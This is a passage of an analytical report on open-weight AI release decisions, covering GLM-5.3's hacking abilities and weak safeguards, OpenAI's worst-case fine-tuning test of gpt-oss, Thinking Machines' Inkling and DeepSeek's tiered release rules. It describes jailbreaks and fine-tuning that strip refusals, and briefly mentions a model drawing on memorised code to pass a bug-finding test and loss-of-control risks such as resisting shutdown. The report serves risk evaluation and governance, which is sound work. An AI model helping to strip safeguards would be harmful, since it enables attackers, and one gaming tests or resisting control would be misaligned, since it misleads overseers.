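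The equation has no separate term for accidents, such as harmful medical advice to a user who didn't intend misuse. Including accidents would strengthen the case for safeguards, because few of these users would want to remove the safeguards. The equation also assumes that defenders use both versions equally widely, and it takes the harm a catastrophe would do as an input instead of estimating it.

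It also gives no credit for tamper resistance. Skilled attackers can use both versions equally soon after release, so a safeguard that holds them up for six months counts the same as one that they remove in an afternoon. A further term could represent the delay. If skilled attackers would do A units of harm a year with the model and the safeguards hold for L years, the delay is worth:

A(1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ

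With A = 200 and a discount rate of 0.25, six months of resistance is worth about 94 units, almost as much as everything else in the starting example, and one day is worth about half a unit. But A should include only harm these attackers could not do with the models they already have. In the hacking example, the new model raised their success 26 points above the level without AI, but the older stripped model already provided 20 of those points. If harm is proportional to success, A falls from 200 to about 46, and six months of resistance is worth about 22 units.

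## The dispute over GLM-5.3, a capable model with weak safeguards

On 28 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April the American company Anthropic had kept a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. Comparing the two decisions allows a partial check on the arguments about irreversible releases and marginal risk.

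### How the two companies released their models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, withheld it from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic considered it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the Chinese model, reports that the trusted defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

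Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first gave it only to selected security partners. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes Z.ai's own results, which show where the model had improved over its predecessor:

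| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting vulnerabilities) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but worse than both at exploiting them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the ExploitBench score for each of the 41 tasks pools what the model achieved across three revisions, so the figure is not a success rate for single attempts.

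Z.ai set the length of the delay before it had finished testing, so the release of the weights did not depend on a safeguard reaching any particular strength. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training is included in the weights that people download.

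### What the assessments found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anthropic's own analysis followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (about 12%), compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (about 14%). If the attempts were independent and both models had the same number of attempts, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time, so the result is not strong evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this test.

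In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker could do with each company's product, but it does not show that Anthropic's built-in safeguards would survive if somebody published Claude's weights. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reported that modified copies of GLM-5.3 without restrictions were already online. In July, CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, had said that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but that users who host such models themselves can circumvent their safeguards anyway (NIST, 2026).

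The security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 in October on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, though it had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Z.ai says its safeguards distinguish malicious work from authorised security testing. That may explain why the model did not refuse requests from professional testers, but a downloaded model cannot reliably identify its user.

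Irregular also tested bug-finding by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to locate them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model drew partly on code it had reconstructed from memory. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to find than a flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models also used remembered code, so this may not change how the models rank by much, but scores on well-known code may overstate what any of them would find in a company's private systems.

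Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, which is consistent with the increase in Z.ai's ExploitBench score. Evidence from a government institute is useful because Z.ai and Anthropic both had commercial interests.

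Although GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, it was six to seven months behind the best closed models of its time by Barry's measure. Mythos Preview was itself almost five months old by late August. The difference in access matters more for marginal risk, since only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, while anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.3.

### A month with little evidence of attacks

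Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the alarm on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, on the blog Interconnects. Lambert pointed out that, more than a month after the release, there was little public evidence of serious attacks. Lambert had objected in April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the case against open weights lumped together too many unknowns.

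The strength of the evidence from the quiet month depends on how many attacks one expected and how many of them would have become public. Suppose attackers carry out r serious attacks a month with the model, and a share s of these becomes public, with the model identified, during the period in question. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing no public reports of one in t months is e^(−rst). The next table uses invented values for r and s. Its first period, 39 days, runs from the release to Lambert's article.

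| Attacks per month | Share that becomes public | Chance of seeing none in 39 days | Chance of seeing none in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 53% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 88% | 72% |

Lambert's evidence is strong against the prediction in the first row. If GLM-5.3 had set off a wave of attacks that shut down hospitals or power grids, people would have noticed. But the month is very weak evidence against a forecast of one attack a month if nine in ten attacks go undetected. Spies and thieves try to stay hidden, and a victim who discovers a break-in may not be able to tell which model, if any, the attacker used. Chmura expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. Such attacks were common before AI, so an increase would be hard to trace to one model.

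A larger share of misuse goes undetected when a model's weights are open, because no provider has records of what attackers do on their own machines. A month without reports of misuse is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Attackers also need time to adopt a new model, and defenders may have closed some of the holes it would have exploited. If so, the lack of visible attacks would be partly a result of Project Glasswing, and would not show that Anthropic was wrong to restrict Mythos Preview. Still, the longer it lasts, the less convincing these explanations become. People who expect serious harm would make their view easier to test by stating how many visible attacks they expect, and by when.

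### What defenders gained

Z.ai argued at the launch that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those chosen by a few closed-model companies. Baptista and Chen describe this as a deliberate challenge to the restricted access around Mythos. Z.ai also released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) noted that companies might get a cheaper way to check their own systems.

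The company had results to support this argument. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) cites Z.ai's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old. Like Anthropic's 10,000, this is a count of flaws found, not fixed. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can now help find and fix flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes installed.

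Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of 143 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. With the rates from Commey's model of head starts, the chance that defenders finish their protections in that time is 62% in the baseline (μ = 2.5) and 18% if defenders are slow (μ = 0.5), calculated as 1 − e^(−143μ/365). Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. During those months, organisations without access to Mythos Preview depended on others to find their flaws. They could start using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws themselves when its weights were released, at the same time as attackers.

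Joshua Saxe, who formerly led AI security work at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* that AI has so far favoured defenders. He also expects states to retrain open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons. These views are compatible because defenders can gain on average while a few well-funded attackers gain a great deal.

### Huang, Amodei and their commercial interests

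The dispute over GLM-5.3 is part of a longer one between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open. He also accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

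In a podcast interview that summer, Amodei gave a different reason for doubting the importance of open weights, calling the subject a "red herring". He argued that outsiders cannot read a model's weights as they can read a program's source code, and that somebody still has to pay to run a large model. He judged a rival's model by how good it was. Fasano and colleagues consider openness a more serious danger than he does, because GLM-5.3 combined strong abilities with safeguards that attackers could easily bypass.

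Both men's companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs AI models, so it gains when thousands of companies run their own. It also publishes open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model with nearly the same abilities can take its customers or force down its prices. *when guardrails go wrong*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, alleges that closed developers are stepping up their lobbying against open-weight rivals because those rivals have almost caught up.

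Anthropic's financial motive is a reason to check its claim, and other testers have checked part of it. CAISI and Japan's institute both found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models, which supports Anthropic's account of what the model can do. Even jyn, who pointed out Anthropic's motive, agreed with its warning. The findings do not show whether the model's release did more harm than good, and both Huang and Amodei have a stake in that question.

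### What durable safeguards would have changed

The released GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 of Irregular's attack scenarios without refusing, so making its existing refusals impossible to remove would have achieved little. Z.ai would first have needed a safeguard that reliably blocked malicious work, and then a way to make that safeguard withstand tampering.

With both, amateurs would probably have lost the most. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, argues that a stronger model helps someone with little skill much more than it helps a state with hundreds of experts. Some amateurs lack the hardware for the full GLM-5.3, which requires at least 217 GB according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But they can rent access or use the smaller Flash version. Le Fil IA reports Anthropic's finding that Flash assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices,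 so cost alone would not stop many people.

Skilled criminals could have gone back to GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. If the two models' scores on ExploitBench and the six-hour ExploitGym were proportional to an attacker's success, perfect safeguards on GLM-5.3 would have denied them 55% to 70% of its exploitation ability. The true share would be smaller if another open-weight model was better than GLM-5.2, and the benefit would end once somebody published an equally capable model without durable safeguards.

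States would have lost less, because they can employ their own experts, retrain other models and perhaps steal a closed one. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reading a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

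A safeguard that was too broad would have hindered defenders. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and promoted it for that purpose, so leaving this knowledge out would have removed much of the product's value. A narrower safeguard might have let the model find flaws but not build complete exploits. Defenders would have kept most of the scanning ability, though they sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real or that a fix works. They could have obtained one from a closed model with vetted access if its owner admitted them.

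## Testing a model with its safeguards removed before release

CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular published their findings on GLM-5.3 after its weights were public. A developer can gather similar evidence before release by attacking its own model. A worst-case test measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and drawn out its harmful abilities.

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They tested the company's gpt-oss differently.

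### How a worst-case test works

The testers first choose a model, a kind of harm and an attack budget. They then:

1. Train the model to stop refusing.
2. Strengthen the abilities an attacker would need, by training the model on material from the field and giving it tools such as a web browser.
3. Give the altered model tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack. For example, they ask it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because they can't have it help make a real pathogen.
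4. Compare the scores with a danger threshold, with existing models, or with both.

The second step matters because an attacker with money and skill can do more than remove refusals. Without it, the test measures only the capabilities the model already has.

A danger threshold is a level of ability that the developer considers too risky to release without strong protection. Comparing a model with this threshold can give a different answer from comparing it with existing models. A model with its safeguards removed might exceed the threshold but add little to what attackers already have, or fall well below the threshold and still be the most dangerous open-weight model so far.

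### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights and the study in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Rewarding gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities.

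The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so it used o3 as a reference point.

For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory procedures that o3 had inserted errors into. The results below are from 2025, and much more capable open-weight models have come out since.

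| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions that depend on hands-on experience | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common answers combined) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below experts |
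| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below experts |

The released version had scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. A developer who tested only that version would not have learned that the model could exceed the expert score.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge and behind it on the other three tests. In the company's model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss instead of a nearly final one, o3 was ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

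Wallace and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable in biology, although its lead was clear only on TroubleshootingBench. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. When they compared the original gpt-oss without browsing, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

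The hacking tests were less concerning. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that the trained model scored three points below o3 on a separate set of professional-level challenges. The training had improved its score by less than the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

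The gain was small partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, since the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information that way in only 4%.

### What OpenAI learned about filtering, and who checked the work

OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half. To see whether this had made the model less capable, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two models performed about equally well in biology, which gave OpenAI little reason to rely on the reduction as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues contrast this result with experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and suggest that the outcome may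 depend on how developers filter the data.

Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures.

According to METR (2025), that ability mattered so much because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's score on it could therefore determine whether OpenAI classed the model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. As a second check, o3 was tested on the new TroubleshootingBench and also scored below the experts. Still, the finding that gpt-oss was below High in biology rested largely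 on tests of one kind of laboratory skill.

METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that their results, along with other evidence, contributed to the decision to release.

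OpenAI reused the results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. The company reasoned in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that the earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. A developer that tests this way has already assumed that the refusals are gone, so it needn't worry that a later version refuses less often.

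### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and audio. The company compared it mainly with other open-weight models and did not claim that it was among the most capable. Willison quotes the company describing Inkling as a good base for customisation, which is a reason to expect that many people will fine-tune it.

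Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested its responses to direct requests for harmful content, and to harmful prompts paired with innocent ones in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

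Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, such as encouragement of self-harm. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. The company used versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do in weapons and hacking without safeguards. It concluded that refusals were not a durable safeguard, and that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. The company followed the same process for the smaller Inkling-Small and reached the same conclusion, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

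The conclusion is plausible, because Inkling was behind the best open-weight models in some relevant general abilities. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 63.8%, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. But the card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals. Inkling's score of 78.0% on the adversarial part of the safety test FORTRESS, slightly higher than that of any other open-weight model in the comparison, is for the model with its refusals in place.

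Thinking Machines added that matching existing models was not enough for a safe release. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores alone would not reveal.

The company proposes releasing future models in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. It might first offer a model on a monitored service, then allow hosted fine-tuning or give vetted defenders access, and release the weights publicly only if the results justify it. Each stage would have to be short, because what defenders learn from a model soon goes out of date.

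Thinking Machines released Inkling without public stages like these. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that on launch day the weights were on Hugging Face and customers could fine-tune the model through the company's service. Inkling-Small came closer to a staged release, because the company previewed it that day and published the weights about two weeks later, after testing. Thinking Machines did not make durable safeguards a condition of releasing either model. It treats removing dangerous knowledge as an open research question.

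### When the decision depends on tamper resistance

A model's safeguards withstand attacks only up to a certain budget. An attacker with a smaller budget has to use the model with its safeguards working, while one with a larger budget can remove them and get the stripped model's harmful ability, which may exceed the danger threshold.

If C is below T, nobody can reach the threshold, whatever R is. The safeguards may still prevent some casual misuse, but the developer does not need them to withstand tampering. If C is at or above T, anyone whose budget exceeds R can reach a dangerous level of ability. The developer can then keep the weights private, or publish them in the belief that no attacker's budget will exceed R while the ability remains dangerous. Publishing is the wrong decision if the developer is mistaken about R.

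A developer whose stripped model is above the threshold may also argue that its marginal risk is low.

| Stripped model | Decision | What the decision relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Publish | The worst-case test |
| Above the threshold | Keep the weights private | The worst-case test |
| Above the threshold | Publish because the safeguards are durable | The safeguards' tamper resistance |
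| Above the threshold | Publish because similar models are already public | The comparison with those models |

None of five developers, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Z.ai, Anthropic and DeepSeek, justified publishing a dangerous model by claiming that attackers could not remove its safeguards. OpenAI published gpt-oss because the model was below the company's capability threshold even with its safeguards removed, and supported the decision by comparing it with other open-weight models. Thinking Machines also relied on a comparison with other open-weight models, but did not publish a threshold that Inkling had to stay below. Z.ai did not make the release of GLM-5.3 depend on whether its safeguards could resist removal. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its capabilities. DeepSeek has also tested its models without their guardrails.

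The estimate of C in the gpt-oss decision assumed that an attacker would not undo one safeguard, the filtering of the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals but did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. The o4-mini comparison suggests that the gain would have been modest.

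Developers may not be able to rely on their models being below the threshold for much longer. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by four to eight months, as they have in general ability, they reached a similar level between late 2025 and spring 2026. The lag in biology may be different, and other companies do not have to use OpenAI's threshold. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, including ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

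Worst-case tests give developers little reason to make safeguards more durable. If testers assume that every safeguard fails, a model with durable safeguards scores no better than one whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes. For durability to affect the results, testers would have to attack the safeguards with a fixed budget and report whether they still worked.

### A later attacker with more money or better methods

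A worst-case test covers only attackers who are no better equipped than the testers. Suppose an attack requires $40 million of computing at the time of the test, which is beyond a seven-figure budget. If that cost halved every year, the attack would cost $5 million after three years, which a seven-figure budget could cover.

Attackers also don't have to pay for all the training themselves. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the retrained model. An attacker with little money could build on that model. OpenAI had placed this scenario outside the study's scope.

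However, few attackers in 2025 had anything as good as OpenAI's training system, so the test may have overstated what most of them could do. It is much harder to say how the test compares with attackers' methods several years later.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing a task among several cooperating agents. OpenAI did not adopt a recommendation to use stronger tools of this kind in all the tests. It had tried some and expected little further gain.

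The hacking results seem especially likely to become outdated. The model often failed because it managed its time poorly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. These are general weaknesses in an AI agent, and someone may later correct them without teaching the model anything new about hacking. OpenAI warns in its model card that the scores are probably lower bounds on what the model can do, so a test meant to find the worst case may have understated it.

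More attempts also raise the chance of success. Wallace and colleagues estimated the percentage of challenges that the model would solve in k attempts with this formula:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt. The exponent α accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail for the same reasons, so that each new one adds less to the chance of success. Under this formula, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, compared with the 12 it was allowed in the main results. An attacker looking for flaws in public code on a private machine might well make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would risk detection long before then.

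### Harms that the test does not cover

The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas, and the study covered two. OpenAI left out the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because it thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and that a little fine-tuning would not change this. In this area, OpenAI tested the released model and a version without refusals, but did not train either to improve.

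Both companies tested the abilities they thought might cause severe harm. A model can pass such tests and still be useful for fraud or for making sexual images of real people. Thinking Machines covered more kinds of misuse in its ordinary tests, but it mentions versions without refusals only in connection with weapons and hacking.

Within each area, testers rely on substitutes for the real activity. Finding an error in a written procedure is easier to score than growing a virus, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The virology tests of gpt-oss left out questions with images because the model cannot read them. OpenAI counted this inability as a limit on the model's usefulness in a laboratory, though an attacker could perhaps get around it by having another model describe the images.

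### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the model had passed. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below experts on two of the tests, but not which scores would have stopped the release.

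METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's decision to release the model because it relied on a shifting standard and on the company's internal framework, without external oversight. Outside reviewers improved the tests, but none of them could stop the release. Transformer also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. Others can criticise OpenAI's method in such detail because the company was open about it.

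Inkling's four outside testers give its assessment some independence, but without the scores for the stripped versions, readers have to trust the company's summary. Incomplete reporting is common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' accounts of their chemical and biological tests against 23 reporting criteria. At least one developer met 16 of these at least partially, but a typical account of a single test met far fewer, so developers could report much more than they usually do. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for audits in which outsiders have full access to the model.

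Better reporting would not resolve unclear test results. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible. Anthropic could still offer the model through a service that it monitors and can switch off. A developer with the same uncertainty about an open-weight model would have to withhold the weights, accept the risk, or trust its safeguards to survive tampering.

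## What open-weight developers say and the release rules they set

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks, which set out for the first time when the company would keep a model's weights private. The document was gone from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on copies others had saved. The removal does not cancel the rules, but outsiders can no longer be sure that DeepSeek follows them.

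DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. It argues that public weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, and let organisations keep their data on their own machines. It accepts that users can modify a downloaded model, and that the safeguards on its own servers do not come with the weights.

### Four risk domains and three tiers

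ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek requires separate approvals for publishing a model's weights and for offering the model through its website and API, so a model cleared for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model that it considers too dangerous to publish.

The company tests each model in four risk domains:

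- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out large-scale attacks on computer systems.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain, release or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or decision-makers with great influence.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could lose the ability to steer, modify or shut down the model, for example because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

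In each domain, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so.

That distinction is less useful for public weights than for a hosted service, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations. DeepSeek would need evidence that a model's reluctance to help with an attack survives tampering before counting that reluctance as protection against a skilled attacker.

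The company then places the model in one of three tiers for each domain by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models available only through controlled services.

| Tier | Ability in the risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
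| L3 | At or above the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, committee approval |

赵 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that a model's overall ranking does not determine its tier. A model with mediocre general abilities could still reach L3 in cyberattacks if it were exceptionally good at hacking, and the strictest conditions would then apply to its weights.

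### The safety margin and the people who approve it

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it is unwilling to cross, from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable those people to do. Once the weights are public, DeepSeek can influence only the last of these.

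At L3, the analysis must show that the risk left after mitigations is far enough below the red line. DeepSeek must record this margin internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. Outsiders might therefore not learn how narrowly a model passed.

The margin also depends on which mitigations DeepSeek counts. Suppose a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon but refuses to. If DeepSeek counts the refusals, it may judge the residual risk to be low and release the model. If it assumes that somebody will remove the refusals, it may judge the same model to be over the red line. Tamper resistance could therefore determine whether DeepSeek releases an L3 model, even if DeepSeek never names it as a condition.

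A new ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases.

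These arrangements give safety staff a formal say, but most committee members work for a company that benefits from a popular release. 刘 doubts more generally that AI companies will enforce their own rules strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the residual risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three possible responses: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability. Refusal training alone would not remove the ability.

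### What "without guardrails" means

DeepSeek requires models to be tested without guardrails before it publishes their weights. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists these tests among the conditions for L2, while 刘 reports that they apply to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. Both accounts can be true if every candidate is tested and an L2 model cannot be approved until its tests are complete.

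The word "guardrails" here refers to service-level safeguards. 赵 says the test involves switching these off and retesting the model to approximate what people get when they download the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) gives the same description. Neither source mentions fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals or training it to be better at causing harm.

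As DeepSeek describes it, the test leaves the model's built-in safeguards in place, so it covers someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss covered an attacker who retrains the model first. DeepSeek's test is still an improvement on testing only the hosted service, because it excludes filters that downloaders never receive.

This could affect a model's tier. The following invented scores are for a hacking test on which the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading controlled model scores 80, both after testers have fine-tuned them to stop refusing.

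| How testers run the new model | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| With DeepSeek's service-level safeguards | 41 | L1 |
| Without them, refusals intact | 57 | L1 |
| After fine-tuning to remove refusals | 66 | L2 |
| After fine-tuning to remove refusals and improve hacking | 81 | L3 |

Switching off the service-level safeguards raises the score but leaves the model in L1, which requires neither a red-line analysis nor committee approval. Only fine-tuning shows that the model belongs in a higher tier. Removing refusals makes little difference if a model rarely refuses hacking tasks, as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it may matter more in biology, as it did with gpt-oss.

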